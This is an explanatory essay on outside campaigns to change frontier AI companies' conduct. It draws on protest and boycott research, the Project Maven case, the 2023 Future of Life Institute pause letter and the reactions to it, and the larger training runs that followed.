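# Outside campaigns that failed to change frontier AI developers' conduct

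## How outsiders can put pressure on an AI company

Since 2023, outsiders have campaigned to change the conduct of the companies that build the most capable AI models. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Street protesters asked for a longer or permanent halt. Critics of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, objected when it dropped its ban on military use of its models and took on defence work. All three efforts appear to have failed, since the companies mostly carried on, but this is less certain because several of their chief executives came out in favour of a slower pace in 2026.

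A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They make their models in large computations called training runs, each of which can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. For a campaigner, it matters whether a company's shares are publicly traded. Meta's are, and so are those of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares between 2023 and 2025, although listed companies had invested large sums in them (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon in Anthropic).

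A company's conduct, as distinct from its leaders' statements, is what it trains, releases and sells, and to whom. A company changes its conduct when it cancels a training run, but not when its chief executive tells a newspaper that AI is moving too fast. Usage policies, the rules a developer publishes on what customers may do with its models, are hard to classify as either, because they govern real sales but the developer can rewrite them whenever it likes.

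### Three questions about any campaign

1. Did the company do what the campaigners asked?
2. Did it do so in time to matter?
3. Would it have done so anyway?

Sociologists who study protest have had trouble defining success. An older approach counted a movement as successful if it achieved most of its goals. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) points out that this works for a movement with one main goal, such as votes for women, but works badly for one with far-reaching aims. Such a movement can fall short of its stated programme and still win a good deal for the people it represents. It can also provoke a backlash, which is a worse outcome than failing to achieve its goals.

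Timing matters more in AI than in most fields. A suffrage law that passes ten years late still gives people the vote, but a pause that begins after a company has trained and released a model does nothing about that model.

The third question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure. Amenta and colleagues note that the people a movement represents sometimes make gains the movement did not cause. One can check whether the change closely followed the pressure, whether companies that faced no pressure also changed, and whether the company had its own commercial reasons to change. Leaked internal documents also help. The wider literature offers no default answer, since some scholars credit movements with most important political change and others think they rarely have much influence. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of the largest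 movements, so it is a poor guide to what a small one should expect.

### When a target gives way

Joseph Luders (2010), in the *Conclusion* to a book on the American civil rights movement, explains the success or failure of campaigns by two costs their targets face. Concession cost is what a company loses by doing what campaigners ask, and disruption cost is what their actions make it lose if it refuses. The company has a reason to yield if disruption cost is higher than concession cost, and leverage is the ability to bring that about.

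The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 in Greensboro, North Carolina, show the mechanism at its simplest. Black students sat down at counters that served only whites, and regular customers stayed away. One Woolworth's manager estimated that this cost his store about $200,000 and said that profits for the year had halved. Managers there and at other stores eventually agreed to integrate, which required them to give up fairly little. Luders argues in *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010) that most white southerners preferred segregation but few benefited significantly from it, which made the system much weaker than opinion in the region suggested.

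Each cost can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the response that Luders predicts for each:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conforms to local custom | Resists firmly |
| High disruption cost | Concedes | Wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

As an example with invented numbers, suppose campaigners want an AI company to drop a defence contract that would bring in $120 million of profit over its life. Dropping it also carries a 25% chance of losing later government work worth $200 million, an expected loss of $50 million. The concession cost is therefore $170 million.

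Now suppose the company refuses. A boycott takes away 100,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year, a loss of $24 million. Thirty researchers resign, and each resignation costs $3 million in delay and replacement, for a total of $90 million. A 10% chance of losing a corporate client worth $100 million adds an expected loss of $10 million. The disruption cost is therefore $124 million, and the company keeps the contract.

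Campaigners can change that result by raising the cost of disruption or lowering the cost of concession. If 50 researchers were ready to leave, the staff loss would be $150 million and disruption cost would rise to $184 million, more than the contract is worth. If instead the government promised not to hold the refusal against the company, the $50 million would disappear, concession cost would drop to $120 million, and the original disruption cost of $124 million would be just enough.

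Two things are easy to miss in this sum. Only losses that conceding would avert belong in it: subscribers who have left for good and won't return whatever the company does give it no reason to yield. And the size of the demand matters enormously. Suppose the same campaigners asked for a six-month pause instead, and that pausing alone would cost the company $4 billion in business lost to rivals. The stronger version of the campaign, at $184 million, would then cover less than 5% of the concession cost. (All these figures, again, are made up.)

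Turner and De Fazio found a weakness in the model when they applied it to the civil rights movement in Northern Ireland, where William Craig was Minister of Home Affairs in 1968. Police had charged marchers with batons in front of television cameras, and London was pressing for reform while loyalist supporters pressed against it. Under the model, Craig should have wavered because both costs were high, but he resisted throughout, even after losing his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also account for ideology and emotion. That seems a fair amendment, and it probably applies to AI companies. A founder who believes that advanced AI is coming regardless, and that his own company had better be the one to build it, will have reasons not to stop that go beyond money.

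### Where leverage comes from

An outsider has no vote in a company's decisions, so the cost has to reach it through something the company needs or fears:

- Law. A court order or a fine imposes a cost that does not depend on the public's mood. Movements fighting private opponents often go to the state for this reason. Amenta and colleagues give the example of equal employment law in the United States, which gave civil rights groups a legal remedy against employers and a government bureau to work with. They also report that protest has most influence early on, in getting an issue onto the political agenda, and less on what happens afterwards.
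- Customers, who can leave. A few large corporate or government buyers may matter more than many individual subscribers.
- Investors. They can sell their shares, vote against management, or decline to join the next round of funding, which is a serious threat to a company that must keep raising money to train its next model.
- Scarce staff. Few people know how to run a frontier training run, and rivals are keen to hire them.
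- Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, electricity and building land.
- Reputation, which works mostly through the others: a company with a bad name has more trouble hiring, selling and keeping regulators away.
- Private information. Outsiders rarely know what a developer is training or what its safety tests found. An employee who does know, and is willing to publish, can give a complaint the evidence it lacked.

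Campaigners tend to use tactics they already know. *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox, 2021) found that traditional activist groups relied on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Boycotts and protests were associated with more media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes with a greater sense of risk among investors. These associations may not be causal, since groups with money and lawyers may choose stronger cases, but they suggest that protests and lawsuits put pressure on different people inside a company.

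Customers seem to be the weakest source of pressure on the list, at least in retail. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied how shoppers responded to media coverage, using records of store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*, consumer-led efforts rarely succeed because shopping habits are hard to change. Stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power.

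The law could also give outsiders a permanent role, so that they don't have to build up pressure again for each dispute. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and called it tripartism. They worried about capture. A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years do better if they cooperate, but the same closeness lets the company win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore bring in a public-interest group as a third party, with the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can.

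Each right addresses a weakness of ordinary protesters, who don't know what the company is doing, have no place in its negotiations with the regulator, and can't compel anything. The right to sue adds the most leverage because it lets a small group put pressure on a company without first gathering a crowd or getting press coverage. One objection is that a company could capture the group as well as the regulator, or that the group could be so zealous that it wrecks sensible agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to capture was to let other groups compete for the role. A more basic difficulty for AI is that the scheme adds a third party to negotiations that must already exist. In March 2023 the United States had no statute governing frontier training runs, so there were no such negotiations to join.

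### What studies of protests and boycotts have found

The most direct evidence on when companies concede comes from *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), in which the organisational sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary by King's business school cited in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King interprets this to mean that managers fear for the company's name more than for its revenue.

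A success rate of 37% is surprisingly high, but it can't be applied to campaigns in general, because every boycott in the sample had already made the national news. The many boycotts that no newspaper covered are missing, and presumably did worse. A concession could also be small. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, gives the example of Toyota, which withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racially stereotyped and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Pulling an advertisement costs a carmaker very little, and the 37% figure doesn't show how often a company gives up its main line of business.

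Other studies measure what investors do. The method is to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then to see how far they depart from that around a protest:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b come from the company's share price over an earlier period, which was 239 trading days in King's work. If a = 0 and b = 1.2, and the market rises by 1%, the shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by only 0.5%, the abnormal return is −0.7%.

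King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against listed companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. According to Brigham Young University's summary of the results, the average protest lowered the share price by 0.4% to 1.0%, and each paragraph of coverage was associated with a further fall of 0.1%. The size of the protest, the number of organisations behind it and whether a boycott came with it made no detectable difference. Share prices fell more after protests over labour or consumer issues, and after protests against companies that were not usually in the news. King and Soule think that investors were reacting to new information about the company. The study does not examine what managers did next.

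King's 2011 article covers 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and distinguishes two ways of hurting a company. Market disruption interferes with its money and other resources, and King measures it by the share price over two days. Mediated disruption works through third parties, chiefly the press, and King measures it by the number of further newspaper articles. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.5% when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage. Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and formal organisation all brought more coverage, but King found that they had no effect on the initial fall, which depended mostly on the target. Large companies were more exposed, and companies with spare resources were better protected. Companies with the best reputations were safe at first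 but then drew 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones.

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, study more than boycotts. Secondary stakeholders are groups, such as activists, that are concerned with a company's behaviour but have no contract with it or ownership in it. Eesley and Lenox collected more than 600 actions by such groups and judged how seriously a company took each one by what the company did rather than what its managers perceived. They propose that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company. If so, a group should expect different answers from different companies, and from the same company to different requests. Boston College's research summary *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* adds that firms have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the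 public appears to regard as legitimate. Firms were also more likely to agree when a group targeted several companies at once.

None of these samples includes a company much like a frontier AI developer, so applying their results to one requires inference. A company without traded shares has no daily price for a protest to lower. Its investors still care about bad news, but they react at the next funding round, months later and in private, if at all. Protesters could instead target listed backers such as Microsoft and Amazon, but this is a weak substitute because AI is only part of what those companies own. Fame probably also protects frontier developers. If protests move investors by giving them new information, they should have little effect on a company whose dangers are already discussed by newspapers every week and by its own executives.

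Boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power, the marketing scholar Yakov Bart told Mello-Klein (2023) in *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?*. For AI, much depends on how good the alternatives are. A boycott of a single developer is feasible because a person can switch chatbots in minutes. Someone who objects to all frontier training has a harder time, because the best substitutes come from other companies doing the same thing. A developer that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, so campaigners have reason to make the same demand of every developer, which is easier when there are only a few.

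Boycotts may also have become less effective since 2005, when King's data end. Northwestern University has since reported his suggestion that companies facing today's frequent boycotts might do better to wait them out.

### Project Maven: Google, 2018

The best-known case of an AI company giving way to pressure came five years before the pause letter, when Google's own staff pressed it over Project Maven. This Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Gizmodo made the contract public in March 2018.

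Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that he cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April. By mid-May about 4,000 employees had signed, and Gizmodo reported that around a dozen were resigning in protest. Alphabet had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, so roughly one in twenty had signed. Academics outside the company published a letter in support.

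On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

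Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out, and Pichai wrote in his principles that the company would go on working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The employees' first demand therefore succeeded only in part, since the contract ended but Google did not cancel it, and the second produced a much narrower promise than they wanted. Less than three months after the project was exposed, Google decided to leave it, although the work went on for about another nine months. It seems unlikely that Google would have left without the pressure. Leaked emails showed executives hoping that the work would grow, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

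Luders's two costs account for this fairly well. Google had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, less than a ten-thousandth of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of about $111 billion. Even the $250 million a year projected in some of the leaked emails would have been under a quarter of one percent. By keeping the contract, Google risked losing AI researchers whom every competitor wanted to hire. The dozen resignations were a small loss, but the 4,000 signatures gave management reason to fear more. The staff also had information that outsiders lacked, and they were asking Google to give up only a sideline.

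The Google employees' success did not extend beyond the company, as the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Their influence within Google did not last either. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

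## March 2023: an open letter asks for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model so far, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its technology in the search engine Bing, while Google was hurrying out a rival chatbot, Bard. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) described the letter as a response to GPT-4.

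The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is less than two pages long and is dated 22 March, although the public first saw it on the 28th. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it.

### What the institute asked for

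The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for "at least 6 months". In practice, this applied to a handful of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, described the target as "a very small pool of actors" and said that other research could continue, as could the use of models already on the market. An early draft of the letter also described GPT-5 as being in training, which OpenAI denied. Wired, which had quoted the draft in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), noted that the draft contained an error.

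The letter asks for a pause of at least six months, with no end date and no explicit test for restarting, though two of its sentences imply very strict tests. It says companies should develop powerful AI systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and that the safety rules they write during the pause should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claims ample legal precedent for the second standard, but its example, the OECD's AI principles, sets a much lower one, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

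The institute also quoted OpenAI's recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task). OpenAI had written that "at some point" outside review before new training runs might be important, and that the leading developers might need to agree to slower growth in the computing power they used. The institute answered, "We agree. That point is now." This was shrewd, because a company can't easily dismiss its own stated view as alarmism. But OpenAI had said only that slower growth might become important at some unspecified time, while the institute wanted a pause.

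The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so no company had to stop while its rivals carried on. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The institute did not say which governments should act, by what date or under what law, and Wired thought a moratorium unlikely within six months. One signatory, Marc Rotenberg, tried to use existing law. That same week, his Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, which would have put legal pressure on OpenAI if the commission had agreed.

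There was a great deal to do during the pause. Developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, and researchers were to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Developers were also to work with policymakers on a list of new institutions:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
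- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research
- institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption

The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but wrote that the pause could help build the political will for it.

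The institute cited human cloning and the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that such a halt was possible. At Asilomar, biologists who had suspended experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The conference is a weaker precedent than it looks, because those scientists were restraining their own work and weren't in a commercial race. Most of the people asking for a pause in 2023 did not run the experiments they wanted to stop.

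### What it left open

GPT-4 was a difficult model to use as a threshold. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, observed that OpenAI had broken with normal practice by giving no details of the model in its technical report. Without those details, another developer could not have calculated whether its next training run would exceed the threshold. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful.

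In its FAQ the Future of Life Institute suggested the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above "some threshold". It gave no number. Elsewhere in the same document it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. A common rule of thumb shows why:

training computation (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

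Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, and FLOP are single arithmetic operations. Suppose GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens (both figures are invented). Training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a rival model with half the parameters and four times the text would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵. A limit set at GPT-4's parameter count would therefore allow the rival, while a limit set at its training computation would not. Neither limit would apply to a company that made GPT-4 itself more useful by connecting it to other software.

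Verification was the more serious gap. The institute wrote in the FAQ that it believed the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In Luders's terms, this is an attempt to lower the concession cost. In the earlier made-up example, where pausing alone cost $4 billion and the stronger campaign threatened $184 million, the $4 billion loss would disappear if every rival paused too. But if the company sees a 25% chance that a rival will secretly keep training and take the business anyway, the expected loss is $1 billion and it still refuses. Even if pausing cost nothing else, the company would agree only if it put that chance below 4.6%.

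So the pause depended heavily on inspection. Wired pointed out that the institute had not suggested how to verify compliance, and the FAQ offered no method either. The most useful tool would have been a way to track large concentrations of computing power, but the institute had listed this among the things to set up during the pause.

### Who signed

Elon Musk attracted the most attention. He ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and had co-founded OpenAI before leaving it in 2018. His foundation was also a major donor to the institute. Some people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, called the idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter. The suspicion became harder to dismiss when Musk launched his own frontier developer, xAI, within four months.

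Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio explained, in remarks quoted by Communications of the ACM, that machines could now converse with people and pretend to be human. Signers from the industry included Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna had also co-founded the institute. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not sign.

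The three DeepMind signatures carried more leverage than most of the others, because a frontier developer depends on its researchers and not on outside signatories such as historians. But three people were too few to amount to a staff revolt. Thousands of Google employees had opposed Project Maven, and they had asked for far less. Nobody who signed the pause letter publicly threatened to resign if DeepMind went on training.

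The letter gained signatures quickly, but sources disagree about the pace. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in Fortune on 29 March. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil claimed over 30,000 in the institute's newsletter. The institute had stopped displaying new names while it checked them, which probably explains most of the difference. Its PDF of 5 May gives 27,565 signatures, and the online copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* later showed 31,810. The institute's own count is safer to use than the figures above 50,000 in some accounts from that spring, which may include entries the institute had not vetted.

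The institute had good reason to check signatures, because at first anyone could add a name, and pranksters added false ones. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* listed false entries for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Readers on the forum LessWrong spotted some of these on the day of release, and one noted in the comment thread *FLI open letter* that Xi's entry misspelled the name of his country. Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed to Pirate Wires that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake, and said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. In its FAQ, the institute blamed a leak on social media before the list was ready. The fake signatures probably did little harm, but Altman's would have been the most valuable on the list, and the episode gave journalists something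 else to write about in the week when coverage of the letter itself mattered most.

Some real signatories had doubts as well. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential danger, but wanted some experience with one model before companies raced to build the next. A day after signing, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the institute to remove his name. Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

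### Why they signed

For their course paper *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories that spring why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early ones with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Those who did not have time for an interview filled in a form.

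Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of them had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the catastrophe described in parts of the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

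These signatories wanted attention. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, thought regulators could change things but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon said he would be content if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to possible regulation, even if the moratorium failed. A few were thinking of the companies themselves. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave developers "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Perilli did not think people with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in their way.

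The sample is small, and it leans towards MIT and towards people the institute had approached personally. About a quarter of those contacted took part, and they may have differed from the rest. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the bias and the small numbers. The result doesn't show what most of the 27,565 signatories believed, and people who said in late April that they had never expected a pause may have been more hopeful in March than they remembered. But the early, expert signatories gave the letter its authority, and if even a good share of them thought the demand unrealistic, the companies had little reason to fear how they would respond to a refusal.

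The letter failed to achieve its stated demand, since no developer paused. But many interviewees wanted it to get the attention of politicians and the public, which it did within a week.

### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whom the institute had cited. The first work in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues on the harms of large language models. They responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), arguing that the institute was drawing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harm that companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without consent, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force developers to disclose their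 training data and model architectures and hold them responsible for their products' outputs. Sarah Myers West made a similar point in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, calling the focus on hypothetical risks a distraction from enforcement that was possible immediately.

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". The concerns are compatible, and Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking. But a campaign gets limited attention and has to focus on one main demand, and a pause on future models would have done nothing for an artist whose work a company had already used.

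Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this last point in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they named a more ordinary one. The institute feared floods of machine-made propaganda, but they pointed instead to careless users trusting wrong answers. They cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of the 77 articles it had published that were drafted with an automated tool. They also thought that exaggerating the models' abilities would help the companies by making them look like creators of something otherworldly and giving them an excuse for secrecy.

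Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that nobody could contain the technology, because the knowledge was widespread and the cost was falling fast. A compressed version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, already ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against trying to recall models already in circulation, but a weaker one against a pause at the frontier. By their own account, the laptop model was in the class of GPT-3, a generation behind, and only a few companies could train something beyond GPT-4. They were more convincing in arguing that new abilities and risks would come largely from connecting models to other software, which the institute's threshold did not cover. Their charge of hype looks less convincing in hindsight. Companies went on to build models far more capable than GPT-4, so it was reasonable in 2023 to worry about systems that did not exist yet.

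Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for twenty years, thought the letter far too weak. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but declined to sign. He expected that a superhumanly intelligent AI, built under anything like current conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. He thought that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years and that humanity would not survive the first serious mistake. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a legal ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted states to track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

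If Yudkowsky's premise is right, six months is plainly too short. The case for the smaller demand is that more people would sign it. James Koppel, who shared much of Yudkowsky's fear, told Struckman and Kupiec that the aim was to get as many people as possible behind "some common ground". Yudkowsky's version would have required the companies to give up far more, and he did not expect governments to adopt it. But it had a practical advantage in that he relied on states to enforce it and did not need the companies to agree. PauseAI, a protest group that started later that spring, also looked to governments for an international halt.

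BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, objected that a pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors", in a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted in July. People often made the same argument about China. The Future of Life Institute had answered in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by building systems they might be unable to control.

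The first half of that answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the institute's case. The institute could answer critics who thought six months was too short by pointing to the words "at least" and to its admission that the governance work would take longer. But it told those who worried about China that the pause would last only six months, and it can't rely on both arguments. If developers had stayed stopped until their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, competitors elsewhere might have had years to catch up. A pause of that length would need China's agreement, which is why Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide one. The institute's phrase "all key actors" could include Chinese developers, but the letter contains no plan for bringing them in.

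### What the companies answered

OpenAI's first reply came from a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who told Wired that the company had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 after training it and was not currently training GPT-5. Altman responded by video link at an MIT event on 13 April. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that he also said the company was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out".

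Altman agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the letter's harshest critics, that much of what mattered was now what companies did with a model after training it. His point about the six months of safety work is less convincing, because OpenAI had delayed a release, while the institute was asking for a halt to training.

If Altman's statement about GPT-5 was accurate, OpenAI was already doing the main thing the institute wanted, for its own reasons, and an observer six months later could not have credited the letter with any gap in training. OpenAI also gave up nothing by making the statement, since "some time" has no fixed length and no outsider could check. The institute might have achieved more by asking Altman to turn the remark into a public promise with a date and an outside inspector. OpenAI would have given up less by agreeing to this in the spring of 2023 than while it had a large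 run under way, though it would still have needed some assurance about Google.

Microsoft and Google did not respond to Wired's requests for comment. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the problem. This slightly misdescribed the letter, which addressed its demand to every leading developer. LeCun, Meta's best-known voice on the subject, wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and did not support it.

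On 30 May Altman signed a one-sentence public warning from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California. It described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that many other leading figures who had not signed the March letter also signed this one. Signing it did not oblige OpenAI to change anything it was doing.

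## After March 2023: why no company paused

The pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for would have run from the end of March 2023 to at least the end of September. No frontier developer announced one, but the companies were doing quite different things in those months, and some had no training run that the letter covered.

### What the developers trained

Google is the clearest example of a company that did not pause. On 10 May, six weeks after the letter, Pichai told Google's developer conference that making AI helpful "relies on continuously advancing our foundation models" (Google, 2023). He announced a new model, PaLM 2, and described a more powerful successor, Gemini, which was still in training (AIwire, 2023). Google unveiled Gemini in December.

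The non-profit Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version of Gemini took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. If those figures are roughly right, Google spent part of the six months training a model with more than twice GPT-4's computation, which the letter had asked every developer not to do.

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024. Its pitch to investors, which leaked in April 2023, described a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download. But neither company is known to have trained anything above GPT-4's scale that year. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the Claude 3 models, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

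Musk was already setting up a competitor when he signed. He had founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, according to a Nevada business filing reported in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A halt above GPT-4's level would not have held back a newcomer and would have given it time to catch up. The timing doesn't prove that Musk signed for this reason, but it supports that suspicion more strongly than the people who held it knew.

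By August 2024, seventeen months after the letter, all five companies had released or announced a model whose estimated computation exceeded GPT-4's. The table lists each company's first such model. It omits OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, because its estimate is almost the same as GPT-4's.

| Developer | Model | Made public | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
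| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |

These figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's computation from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore have used less computation than GPT-4.

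Training runs have clearly kept growing. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 14 of them have a higher estimate than GPT-4. Another eight, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no estimate. The list stops in mid-2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's. Grok 4 was developed by xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter. Spending has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

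### Did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI is the only company that arguably paused. Altman had said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that it had no plans to start in the next six months. If OpenAI kept to that, it did not train GPT-5 before mid-November, a longer wait than the minimum pause the letter requested.

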